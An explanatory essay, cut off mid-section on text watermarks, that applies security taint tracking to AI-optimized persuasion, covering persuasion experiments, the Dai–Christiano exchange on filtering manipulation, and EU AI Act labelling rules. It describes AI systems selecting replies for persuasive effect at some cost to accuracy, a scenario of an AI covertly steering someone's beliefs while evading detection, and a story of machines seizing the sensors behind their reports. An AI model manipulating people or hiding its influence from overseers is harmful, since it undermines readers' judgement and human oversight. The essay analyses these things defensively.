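# Quarantining Optimized Persuasion by Tracking Where AI-Generated Arguments Come From

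## How security systems track untrusted data, and what changes when a person is the one protected

Information-flow control, a branch of computer security, attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along as programs copy and combine the data, and uses it to decide where the data may go. Engineers have worked on it since the 1970s, first to keep military secrets out of unclassified files and later to keep hostile input away from databases and operating systems. A newer problem, optimized persuasion, raises the question of whether the same methods could protect a person's judgement. Optimized persuasion is content that someone produces or selects because they predict it will move a reader towards a chosen belief or act, whether or not the content is true. If readers cannot recognise such content from its wording, its provenance might still help them. Provenance is the record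 of who or what made the content, from what, under which instructions and for which goal.

### How far a conversation with an AI moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated a political statement before and after chatting with a model instructed to argue for one side, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 11.8 percentage points relative to the control group, and the August 2024 version moved it 8.6 points.

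Model size explains little of that. On the researchers' fitted curve, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 1.6 points, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Post-training (further training after a model has learnt to predict text) raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the wording of the instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive instruction told the model to supply facts and evidence. It scored 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive, and it also did better than storytelling and moral appeals.

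One of the post-training methods is a clear example of optimized persuasion. The team trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. On commercial models that were already heavily post-trained, it added only 0.6 points on average.

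*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with crowd workers, professional canvassers and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, in four experiments with 6,923 people. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points, and beat the canvassers by 5.9. Eight hours of coaching against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. When the AI was limited to about 50 words a message and slowed to a minute and a half per reply, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did.

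These effects were measured in paid volunteers who had a 14-minute text chat with a stranger, and they fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. The most important result for tracking origins is that listeners could not tell for themselves how much of what they heard was false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

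### Why optimizing for effect yields good arguments and bad ones

Philosophers usually distinguish persuasion from manipulation. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) call an AI's output rationally persuasive when it works by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative when it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite medical evidence and shame the client's body in the same session.

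A reward model that scores predicted opinion change does not account for this distinction, so the reader gets whichever claim scores highest, whether it is a sound fact or a half-truth. In the 2025 experiments, adding the reward model to open models made them more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Yet when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. Falsehood looks like a by-product of making many claims. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate.

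Even a fully accurate collection of claims can manipulate, though. The 2026 experiments could not establish why more claims persuade more. Readers may give each claim a little weight as evidence, or they may use a mental shortcut and take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The text is the same either way. A rule based on origin avoids having to determine how readers process a message, because whether someone selected the message for its effect can be recorded when it is made. However, such a rule will hold back good arguments along with bad ones.

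### Labels and the order they come in

A file permission controls whether a program may open a file, but not where the program copies the contents afterward. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) start their survey, *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, from the point that neither access control nor encryption directly enforces a rule about where information ends up.

The mathematics comes from Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Her model has a finite set of labels, a relation between labels and an operation that combines them. $A \to B$ means that information labelled $A$ may flow into a place labelled $B$. $A \oplus B$ is the label of anything computed from one input labelled $A$ and another labelled $B$. A program that computes $b$ from inputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is secure if the combined label of the inputs may flow to the label of $b$:

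$$a_1 \oplus \dots \oplus a_n \to b$$

Denning argues that the relation must be a partial order to be consistent. Information may always stay where it is. If it may go from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$, it must also be allowed to go from $A$ to $C$, because otherwise a program could get around the ban by going through $B$. Two labels that flow freely into each other count as one label. When data with different labels is combined, the result must take the lowest label that both inputs can flow into. A structure with these properties is a lattice, and it allows for labels that do not outrank each other. For example, in an office that holds medical and financial records, neither label is higher than the other, but a letter that draws on both kinds of record carries both labels and may go only to a place cleared for both.

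Secrecy labels stop information from getting out. Protecting a reader calls for the reverse, and the classic treatment is MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force. Biba describes the threat, in a phrase that suits the present subject rather well, as a system being "improperly persuaded" to change its behaviour. Every program and file gets an integrity level, and data may flow only from higher levels to equal or lower ones. In one version of the scheme, a program $s$ that reads a file $o$ ends up with the level

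$$il'(s) = \min(il(s),\, il(o))$$

so that a result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. With just two levels, trusted and untrusted, the untrusted label is what programmers call taint: it means "derived from an untrusted source", and it passes to whatever a program computes from the data. Data enters at a source and does its harm, if it does any, at a sink.

Biba worked out several policies for programs that try to read data less trustworthy than themselves. Strict integrity forbids the reading. The ring policy allows it but makes the program responsible for checking what it reads. The low-water mark policy, which the formula above describes, also allows it but lowers the program's level to match the data's until the program is restarted. If a lowered program also lowers the files it writes to, careless reading eventually brings everything down to the lowest level in the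 system. Biba judged that variant ill-suited to real computers. It is an example of label creep, a familiar problem in government secrecy, in which restrictive labels spread until nearly everything carries one and they stop being useful. Biba also sketched a milder policy that blocks nothing and only records, for each file, the lowest level of information that could have gone into it.

The usual remedy for label creep is a rule for removing labels. Endorsement lets a system treat untrusted data as trusted after a check, and declassification similarly lets it treat secret data as public. Before the check, quarantine keeps untrusted content where it can be examined but can't affect anything else.

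Copying is the easy case to follow. Denning calls it explicit flow, and sets it apart from implicit flow, in which one value influences another without any copying. She gives a short program, due to J. S. Fenton, in which $a$ carries a restrictive label and everything else starts clean:

```
b := c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

At the end, $b$ always equals $a$ but still has a clean label. When $a$ is true, the program skips the assignment to $c$ that would have passed on the label, so $c$ stays clean, and $c$ determines $b$. Skipping the assignment therefore conveys the value of $a$ without its label. Denning's fix is to have the compiler examine the program before it runs and raise the label on every variable that could have been influenced, including on paths not taken.

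The reward model from the 2025 experiments influenced readers in much this way. The chatbot drafted all twelve replies and the reward model chose one, so the chosen reply contained no words from the reward model. Most of the evidence of optimization was in the eleven rejected replies, which nobody saw. A label for optimized persuasion therefore has to come from a record of the selection.

### A surname typed into a web form

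Perl, a programming language long used for websites, has a taint mode that shows most of these parts at work. The SEI, a software engineering institute at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it as a simple model for detecting flaws such as SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types reaches a database as a command. Suppose a shop's page asks for a surname and looks up the orders under it:

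```perl
$surname = <STDIN>;        # from outside: tainted
$query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" . $surname . "'";
                           # part tainted, so all tainted
```

A hostile visitor types a name into a form, followed by an apostrophe and an instruction to delete the table. The form is the source, and the database that would receive the query is the sink. When the program joins the typed value to a string its programmer wrote, the whole query becomes tainted. According to Perl's security manual, the language's built-in checks cover commands that start a shell or alter files, directories or processes. They don't cover database queries, so the programmer has to set the database library to make the same check. The program then halts with an error before sending the query.

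To release the value, the programmer tests it against a pattern. The manual's example accepts only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, dots and the at sign, and Perl returns the matching part of the text untainted. The attack fails this test because it contains an apostrophe, but the legitimate name O'Brien fails for the same reason. A pattern that accepted any character would let both through, because Perl has no way to evaluate whether a check is adequate. The manual also recommends a form of quarantine for risky operations such as opening a file. The program starts a second process, removes its special permissions, and has it do the work and return only the data.

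Two gaps in Perl's taint mode matter for persuasion. If a program uses a tainted value to choose between two clean sentences, taint mode does not mark the chosen sentence as tainted, so it misses this kind of implicit flow. Perl also lets a program print tainted text to a human reader without checking it, because the design does not treat a person as a sink.

### A reader in place of the database

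Put the reader's judgement where the database stood, and each part has a counterpart of some kind.

| Part | In the web form | With a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The form field | An AI system with instructions to persuade |
| Label | Taint on the typed value | A mark giving the text's origin and purpose |
| Combination | The query is tainted because the surname is | An article that draws on the AI's text inherits the mark |
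| Sink | The database | The reader's judgement |
| Implicit flow | A tainted value picks a clean sentence | A persuader picks which true facts to send |
| Endorsement | The pattern match | A check of the argument by someone the reader trusts |
| Quarantine | The process without permissions | A place where someone else examines the text first |
| Label creep | Every value in the program is tainted | Nearly everything worth reading carries the mark |

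The mark in the second row could be an identity disclosure, which shows only that the content is AI-generated or that the speaker is an AI. It could also be an intent disclosure, which describes what the AI was instructed to make readers believe and by what means. Intent disclosure is closer to what a reader would want to know about optimized persuasion. The participants in the 2026 experiments received neither disclosure.

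Methods for tracking untrusted data may not work for protecting people, because people do not pass on the labels attached to what they read, a belief cannot be deleted, and reading is itself the harmful act.

Denning's model allows a user to be treated as an object with a label, like a file, but in practice most users' labels are fixed. If someone with a fixed label reads a marked argument on Monday and repeats it to a friend on Friday, the mark is lost and the friend hears the argument as the word of a trusted person. Under the alternative, Biba's low-water mark, everything this person says after Monday is suspect. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, so this rule would soon mark nearly everybody. Either way, some trust in the speaker is unavoidable. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes on Biba's model, points out that people can introduce bad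 information without having read any, whereas they can't leak a secret they haven't read.

An engineer can restart a program that has taken in bad data, or reset its variables to their earlier values. People can forget bad information, but forgetting is slower and less selective. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) can at least keep a log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what influenced a conclusion and what evidence supports it, both of which such a log can show. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. If the log records both influence and evidence, an engineer could find the decisions that rest on the false item and redo them. A person who learns that an argument they heard last month came from a persuasion engine can stop citing it, but has no list of the other opinions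 it influenced.

The biggest mismatch between protecting a program and protecting a person is in reading. Perl lets a program read tainted data freely because the harm comes later, at the sink, which leaves time for a check. The ring policy depends on the same interval, but a person who reads an argument to decide whether to let it in is already exposed to its influence. A warning beside the text may not help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which a plain notice that the adviser was an AI did no better than no notice. Strict integrity would work, but it would rule out reading anything marked, including the accurate majority of what these systems write. Someone else could check the text instead, but a human checker would have the same weakness, and an AI checker would have to separate evidence from manipulation,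 a distinction that El-Sayed and colleagues found very hard to maintain.

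## The exchange between Wei Dai and Paul Christiano on filtering manipulative messages

A person can't safely decide whether to read an argument by reading it, so something else has to read it first. In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, argued over whether AI systems could do this screening. The exchange took place in a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

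### The setting

Dai had this worry before the thread began. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, quotes Dai's forecast of software that takes any conclusion and any audience and returns the most convincing arguments. Once it exists, Dai wrote, people won't be able to join a discussion without putting their values at risk. Kokotajlo also cites another forum user, Benquo, who asked whether taking arguments at face value might already be a security vulnerability for most people.

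The essay, which the Center on Long-Term Risk also published, lists six kinds of tool. "Analyzers" extend the focus groups and A/B tests that campaigns already run, "feeders" are recommendation algorithms, and a "coach" reads a conversation and tells its user what to say next to win the other person over. The others are chatbots, drugs that make people suggestible, and inputs that would turn an AI against its owner. Kokotajlo expected such tools to improve mainly because they depend on big data and AI, which were advancing rapidly. He also expected faster feedback to help, since software can learn constantly from a whole population, while earlier propagandists had only slow, noisy signals. He predicted gradual progress, improving defences and some decline in how well societies reason together, and gave a 5% chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment. He thought it possible but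 not probable that the truth would win out if every side had the same tools. He wrote that chatbots "might become actually good", and they have since beaten championship debaters in experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026).

The thread took place in the comments on a piece of fiction by Christiano, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In the story, machine learning systems run factories, investments and armies, and people judge them by results because they can no longer follow the reasoning. Every report is reassuring until the machines seize the sensors that produce the reports. Dai asked what would stop people from going collectively insane before then, as nations, factions and individuals aimed AI-written propaganda at each other.

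### Software that reads the message first

Christiano replied that the AI systems in his story still work well enough to defend people, so most people never see hostile content. Dai asked how that would be possible unless everyone retreats into a bubble of AIs and humans they trust.

Christiano's answer combined several protections. He would ignore messages from strangers, who usually could not make him see their text any more than they could shoot him. Automated systems would screen most messages before he saw them and label each with its intended effect, so he could decide whether to read it and how to respond. People who wanted his attention would normally have to put up a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. The labels are a form of intent disclosure provided by the recipient's own systems rather than the sender, and whether readers use such information well would have to be tested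 in experiments.

The filter depends on what one might call the parity argument. Suppose a manipulator can tell that

$$P(\text{Paul does } X \mid \text{Paul reads } Y)$$

is high, for a reason that Paul would not endorse on reflection. Then a defender of similar ability can tell the same thing, and can warn him or hold the message back. Christiano thought this clearest where the attacker generates many messages and picks the one that scores best, because the defender can score them too. Against the chatbots of Hackenburg and colleagues, a defender who had a copy of their reward model could run it on the reply that arrived and get the same score. A defender with a weaker model, or with less information about the reader, could not.

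Deposits cover some of what the filter misses, because an attacker loses money even if the defender recognises the manipulation only afterwards or only rarely. With a deposit of $100 and a one-in-fifty chance of detection, each manipulative message costs its sender $2 on average, and an honest correspondent pays nothing. Christiano had in mind actions that he would judge harmful on reflection, but a victim whose values have shifted under manipulation may sincerely see no harm in it and so not complain.

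He did not present any of this as a guarantee. People would differ in how careful they were, and those who were easiest to manipulate would in some sense "drop out" of influencing the future for a while. He expected many of them to return later with help from states that still cared about them. He suspected that the problem might be too hard for civilization to cope with, though not especially hard in principle, and compared it to cybersecurity.

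### An ordinary conversation about ethics

Dai thought the filter was the most important part of this and couldn't see how it would work. He described an attack in which he tells his AI assistant to talk with Christiano in his name, for years if necessary. The assistant's goal is to maximize the chance that Christiano adopts some religion, ideology or moral theory and starts to spread it among his friends, while keeping the chance of detection as low as possible. Dai asked how Christiano's software would distinguish this from a real conversation with Dai about ethics, and he asked for one concrete sentence that the software might output.

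He then tried to design the filter himself. Christiano's AI could keep a model of what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say, and treat anything the model rated as unlikely as a sign that someone had manipulated him. But people change their minds for good reasons, so the model would have to predict honest changes of mind as well. If Dai reached a conclusion the model had not predicted, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it would raise his risk of being blocked, and ask if he still wanted to say it. Moral progress would then depend more on what filters predict and let through than on what people think. For example, a filter trained on respectable opinion in 1700 would presumably have flagged the early abolitionists.

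Errors in such a filter could also become permanent. To correct it, people would have to discuss its faults, and the same filter would screen that discussion. Nobody could distinguish a colleague who wanted to improve the model from an attacker who wanted to weaken it. This is worse than ordinary label creep, because people in an office that marks too many documents secret can still discuss the problem.

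Christiano said he would rather judge the effects of what someone says than model the speaker and estimate whether they are malicious or compromised. The right response would then depend on the message. If the message makes a false claim or invites a false inference, the software explains the error. If it contains a threat, the software helps the reader follow their chosen policy on threats. Such a filter doesn't penalise someone for saying something out of character.

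The filter has to be able to detect errors, and Dai's attack targets this requirement. A conversation about philosophy may lead to a false conclusion that neither the reader nor the reader's AI can recognise as false. Dai argued that catching the error would require having solved metaphilosophy, the question of which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true answers about philosophical problems.

At this point Christiano realised that they had been imagining different situations. He had pictured people under attack while going about their ordinary business, while Dai had pictured people trying to answer hard moral questions together, with saboteurs among them. For Dai's case, Christiano suggested that people instead tell their AIs to stop treating untrusted data as evidence about what is good. Developers of AI agents have tried something similar, restricting what an overseeing model may read.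 Christiano hoped that people would put off their big moral questions until the dangerous period was over, but worried that they would keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to interfere.

In another post, Christiano wrote that building AI which does what its users intend does not solve the persuasion problem, and that groups might have to deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. Dai commented that small groups with high trust could still think well, but mistrust between groups would stop them from sharing what they learnt.

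### Protecting the AI's decisions from the user's changed mind

Christiano also gave a small model of how a defending AI might handle a judgement that someone has tampered with. Let $X$ be the judgement that a person would reach after ideal reflection. The AI can't observe $X$, but it can observe $X'$, the judgement the person actually reaches after living and talking in society. It acts on $X''$, its best guess about $X$. An attacker sends a message $M$ to distort $X'$, hoping that this will also distort $X''$.

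If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, including that the attacker sent $M$, the attacker can't predict which way $X''$ will move, because anyone who can predict which way they will revise an estimate should already have revised it. So if reading $M$ predictably pushes $X'$ upwards, the AI knows this and treats $X'$ as a less informative guide to $X$.

This protects the AI's actions, but the person has still read $M$ and believes what it led them to believe. In the terms of information-flow control, Christiano has moved the sink, so the quarantine now covers the decisions the AI makes on the person's behalf. An AI that follows the rule will sometimes act against its user's stated opinion on the grounds that the opinion is contaminated. Some users would want this, but many would be furious.

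Christiano listed complications of his own. Nobody has a definition of ideal reflection. An AI that defers to its user does more than treat the user's opinion as evidence. Other people's behaviour is also evidence about $X$, and an attacker may know things about those people that the defender doesn't. He guessed that the last complication troubled Dai and built his final example around it.

### Ten drafts and one message

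In the example, an attacker samples a few things a person might plausibly say and sends the one that most raises the reader's estimate of $X$. Any of them alone would be a fair contribution to an honest discussion. Christiano supposed that natural samples would lead to a good outcome, but that constant selection would let errors build up and lead to a bad one.

Suppose there are ten drafts, and the effects of natural messages on the reader are normally distributed. The largest of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to a University of Washington table of ranked draws. By sending the draft with the largest effect, the attacker gains that much with each message without writing anything a person would not have written.

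A defender who can rank natural messages by their effect can use a message's rank as evidence of whether the sender selected it from several drafts. Let $u$ be the share of natural messages that are weaker than the one that arrived. For an honest sender, $u$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the sender chose the strongest of ten drafts, the probability that $u$ falls below a given value is that value to the tenth power, because all ten drafts have to fall below it. The density is therefore $10u^9$, which is also the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the message should multiply the odds that the sender is selecting. A message at the 90th percentile multiplies the odds by 3.9, while one at the median divides them by about 51, because a selecting attacker would hardly ever send anything so weak.

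Statisticians often add up such evidence in nats, the natural logarithms of these factors. Averaged over the messages that an attacker who picks the best of $n$ would send, the evidence is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $n = 10$ this comes to 1.40 nats, or odds of about 4 to 1 per message. Five messages give 7.0 nats, or about 1,100 to 1. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is an upper limit, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when any particular draft is very improbable, as with a paragraph of free text. If the persuader has only two stock replies to choose from, each equally likely, the evidence per message cannot exceed 0.69 nats, however many drafts there are.

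This is the best case for the parity argument, and it supports what Christiano said. A defender could not tell at first whether one strong message was chance or manipulation, but after a few would notice that they all leaned the same way. This evidence of selection doesn't depend on how well the manipulation works. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that their reward model helped commercial models less than open ones because commercial models give more uniform replies, so it had less to choose between. A defender with the exact ranking would see the same evidence of selection with either kind of model.

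The odds fall quickly once the assumptions weaken, though. The table keeps the ten drafts and changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Evidence per message (nats) | Odds of selection after five messages |
|---|---|---|
| One sender, every message selected, honest distribution known | 1.40 | 1,100 to 1 |
| Honest people also think of three arguments and send the best | 0.50 | 12 to 1 |
| Honest arguments on this topic may be just as strong on average | 0.22 | 3 to 1 |
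| The attacker selects only one message in five | 0.07 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Five senders with one message each | 1.40 | 4 to 1 against each sender |

With five senders, if one correspondent in a hundred is an attacker, odds of 4 to 1 raise the probability that any given sender is an attacker from 1% to about 4%, and few people would block a stranger on that basis. A defender could pool the five messages and conclude that somebody is probably selecting. It would then have to rule out that five honest people had found the same good argument, and blocking all five would silence any honest senders among them.

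An attacker can also delay detection by diluting the attack. If the attacker optimizes one message in five and sends the first draft otherwise, the average message has a fifth of the effect but leaves only about a twentieth of the evidence. It takes about a hundred such messages to reach the odds that five fully selected ones gave, and by then the attacker has exerted about four times as much total influence.

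Christiano conceded the third row of the table. Suppose the defender, who unlike the attacker has not seen the natural samples, does not know how strong honest arguments for $X$ are on average. A run of messages 1.5 standard deviations above the expected mean may come from an attacker, or the case for $X$ may be better than the defender thought. The defender can then detect an attacker only by the spread, because selected messages vary less than natural ones, and a defender who doesn't know the natural spread can't do that either. In Christiano's words, the defender "can't tell whether an output is surprisingly X-inducing" or whether good reasoning just leads to $X$.

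Christiano thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on knowledge that other people have but the reader and the reader's AI lack, or when the reader wants to defer to a process involving other people. In practice this exception covers many cases, since someone who already has the relevant knowledge has less need to discuss the question.

### What the record would have to contain

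Only a provenance record could give the defender what the attacker has seen, and the example shows roughly what would have to go in.

The first item is the attacker's goal. The calculation assumed that the defender knew which conclusion the attacker was pushing and could rank messages by it. A defender who has to consider a thousand equally likely conclusions needs 6.9 nats to identify the right one. Five messages provide little more than that, which leaves the odds at about even.

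The record should also include the number of drafts and how the sender chose among them. People in ordinary conversation might choose the best of three arguments, but not the best of a thousand. Ideally the sender would keep the rejected drafts, so that a checker could see the natural samples that Christiano's defender lacked. The count should include earlier selection too. A campaign may have tested a message on other readers, as Kokotajlo's analyzers do, or a developer may have trained the model on past successes. Hackenburg and colleagues tried such training with the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment and found no significant increase in persuasion. A better method might produce one, and then even a model's only draft would be the result of optimization.

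The last item is the data that the sender held about the reader. A message tailored to one person can look average to a defender that ranks messages by their effect on people in general. Tailoring has added little in experiments so far, so a short record could most easily leave this item out. That could change if senders come to hold years of someone's conversations.

A simple label can leave out much of this information, as a field experiment on Reddit shows. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model picked the one to publish through a single-elimination tournament. For some posts, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. A researcher checked every reply for harmful or unethical content. The label "Written by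 AI and reviewed by a human" would have been true of these replies, but it would have omitted the 15 losing drafts and any profile of the poster.

An attacker has no reason to fill in such a record truthfully, but the deposits and liability in Christiano's scheme could discourage lying. If an auditor can inspect the sender's logs, it is easier to prove that a sender declared one draft and made sixteen than to prove that a message manipulated someone. A sender could therefore lose a deposit for a false declaration without anyone having to settle what good reasoning is. The reader's software would still need a rule for senders who refuse to declare anything. If most honest people also declare nothing, treating that as suspicious would block most of them.

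Knowing who wrote a message isn't enough to tell whether it was optimized to persuade. A lobbyist might collect ten letters from volunteers and have a model pick the one most likely to move a particular legislator. That letter is optimized persuasion, even though a human wrote every word. A mark that records only whether a machine wrote the words would miss it. The same mark would flag a letter that a widow wrote to the legislator in Polish and had a model translate, though nobody optimized it.

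## The European Union's rules for marking AI-generated text

European law now requires, roughly, a mark that records whether a machine wrote the words, but not why. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It imposes duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, the organisations and professionals that use them.

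### Who has to tell readers what

| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI | Provider | Cases where this is obvious |
| Mark output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable | Provider | Help with standard editing; output that doesn't substantially alter what the user put in |
| Disclose that AI generated or altered a text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

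Each duty also has an exception for some police work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the terms, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. The Commission reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety and any scientific or cultural development that people might debate. It counts a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. A newspaper website's AI summary of an article on a town council decision therefore needs a label, unless an editor has reviewed it. A private letter doesn't need one, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot writes for the one person who asked.

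People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so a hobbyist who fills a forum with AI-written arguments about immigration doesn't have to label them. A platform that merely carries other people's text is not a deployer either. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks, but the AI Act doesn't require them to.

The rules are weakest for one-on-one conversations with chatbots, where researchers have measured the largest persuasive effects. The chatbots in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues talked with one person at a time, so their text was not published. If a company ran such a chatbot in the EU today, users would have to know that it was an AI, and its text would have to carry a hidden mark. Article 50 would not require anyone to disclose that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade or that a reward model chose its replies.

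The timing of the disclosure suits the problem better, because readers need a warning before they read. Each new reader must get the disclosure no later than their first exposure to the text. It must be noticeable under normal conditions, so a line in the terms of use is not enough.

Legislators amended the AI Act shortly before these duties began. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT, and postponed several other deadlines. Its only concession on Article 50 was to give providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. That period is now over. Texts published before August need no label, but a text generated in July and published in September does. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

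*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical instructions. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission has judged it adequate, so regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow it. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the part on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 192 for the part on visible labels. Amazon and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show by other means how they meet them.

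For visible labels, the Code offers a free icon with the letters "AI", in versions that add "generated" or "modified". The icon goes at the top of a text or near its headline. Bontcheva and her co-drafters state that the disclosure is meant to tell people only that content has an artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy.

### An editor's approval removes the label

The exemption for reviewed text works as an endorsement rule. AI-generated text must carry a label unless a person has checked it and a person or organisation has taken legal responsibility for publishing it. The publisher must also make the responsible party's contact details easy to find.

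For the check to count, the European Commission requires reviewers to know the subject and examine the substance of the text, with fact-checking as the minimum. Alternatively, an editor with the power to change or reject the text on its merits may exercise control over it. Spelling corrections, an editorial policy that nobody applies, and a review by another AI don't count. An AI-assisted translation of a human-written article qualifies if a person has reviewed the translation, but a self-published, AI-written book on climate change that nobody has reviewed doesn't qualify.

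The exemption lapses if an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. This is good security practice because an editor's approval should cover only the version the editor read. Similarly, a checked value in Perl becomes tainted again when a programmer appends fresh input to it.

However, only the publisher checks before publication. The Code lets news organisations that already follow editorial standards under media law rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must record who is responsible and which staff and procedures they have assigned to review. Bontcheva and colleagues specify that signatories need not document the review of each text.

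After publication, national market surveillance authorities can investigate on their own initiative or in response to a complaint. Readers have little basis for complaining, because an unlabelled article looks the same whether a journalist wrote it, an AI wrote it and an editor reviewed it carefully, or an AI wrote it and nobody reviewed it. If a detector found the AI provider's hidden mark, it would be unlikely that a journalist wrote the article, but the mark wouldn't show whether an editor had reviewed it. The regulator could ask for the publisher's review policy, but even an excellent policy wouldn't show that anyone had followed it for that article.

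A regulator could use the staffing overview that the Code requires to calculate how much time editors have for each article. Suppose a website publishes 300 AI-written articles a day and employs two editors who each work eight hours. They have just over three minutes per article, which is not enough to check the facts in many of them. The regulator could catch a content farm this way, but not an organisation that publishes one carefully made article a week.

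Optimized persuasion could easily come from the second kind of publisher. For example, an advocacy group could have a model draft sixteen articles in favour of a pension reform and publish the one that a reward model predicts will persuade the most readers. If a pensions expert first confirms every figure and the group's director accepts editorial responsibility, the article meets both conditions and can appear without a label. The review has some value, since the figures are right and readers know whom to hold responsible. But the expert has no reason to ask about the other fifteen drafts, and the facts that the chosen draft leaves out may matter more than the ones it contains. The exemption is therefore the wrong endorsement rule for optimized persuasion, because it depends on review and editorial responsibility rather than on how the article was selected.

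Newsrooms use AI to summarise, translate and tidy their articles. Without the exemption, every such article would carry a label, and readers would soon learn to ignore it. The exemption limits this label creep, but it also makes a missing label hard to interpret. Readers may take it as a sign that a human wrote the text, or even that the text is reliable. In a survey reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with images. Labelling AI-generated images made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made ones.

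The exemption covers only the visible label, not the provider's separate duty to mark output. A detector may therefore identify an article as AI-written even though the publisher has lawfully left it unlabelled.

### What a signature on a file covers

The Code relies on two methods for the hidden mark: signed metadata stored in the file alongside the text, and a watermark, which is a pattern in the choice of words.

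To sign a file, the provider's software writes a short record stating that the content is AI-generated and computes a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the content. It then signs the record and the hash with a private key held only by the provider. Anyone with the matching public certificate can check who signed the file and whether the record or the content has changed since. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only existing technology that meets the Code's description. C2PA is a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, and its records can also include the author and the editing history.

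The signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true or complete. The Code requires providers to record only that AI generated or altered the content. It encourages them to add the company, the system and the time, and to leave out sensitive information about users or business. Under the Code, providers may also keep searchable logs of their output, but this creates no general duty to record prompts. In a persuasion campaign, the goal would usually appear in the prompt. The required record also omits rejected drafts and any profile of the reader.

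Metadata is easily lost. A PDF, a Word document or a web page can carry a signed record, but someone who copies a paragraph from it into an email copies only the characters. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that taking a screenshot of an image also removes the record, and that platforms that don't support the standard may strip it. Readers can use a signature to detect tampering, but not to detect that the record has been removed, because a file that has lost its record looks like any file that never had one.

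Under the Code, AI companies should preserve existing metadata when a user feeds marked content into their systems, and should forbid users from deliberately removing it. Free-form text, such as plain text in a chat window or a forum post, can't hold metadata, so neither measure helps and the Code requires only a watermark.

### Counting green words

The best-known text watermark comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and picks at random, with high-scoring tokens more likely to win. The watermark changes these scores slightly:

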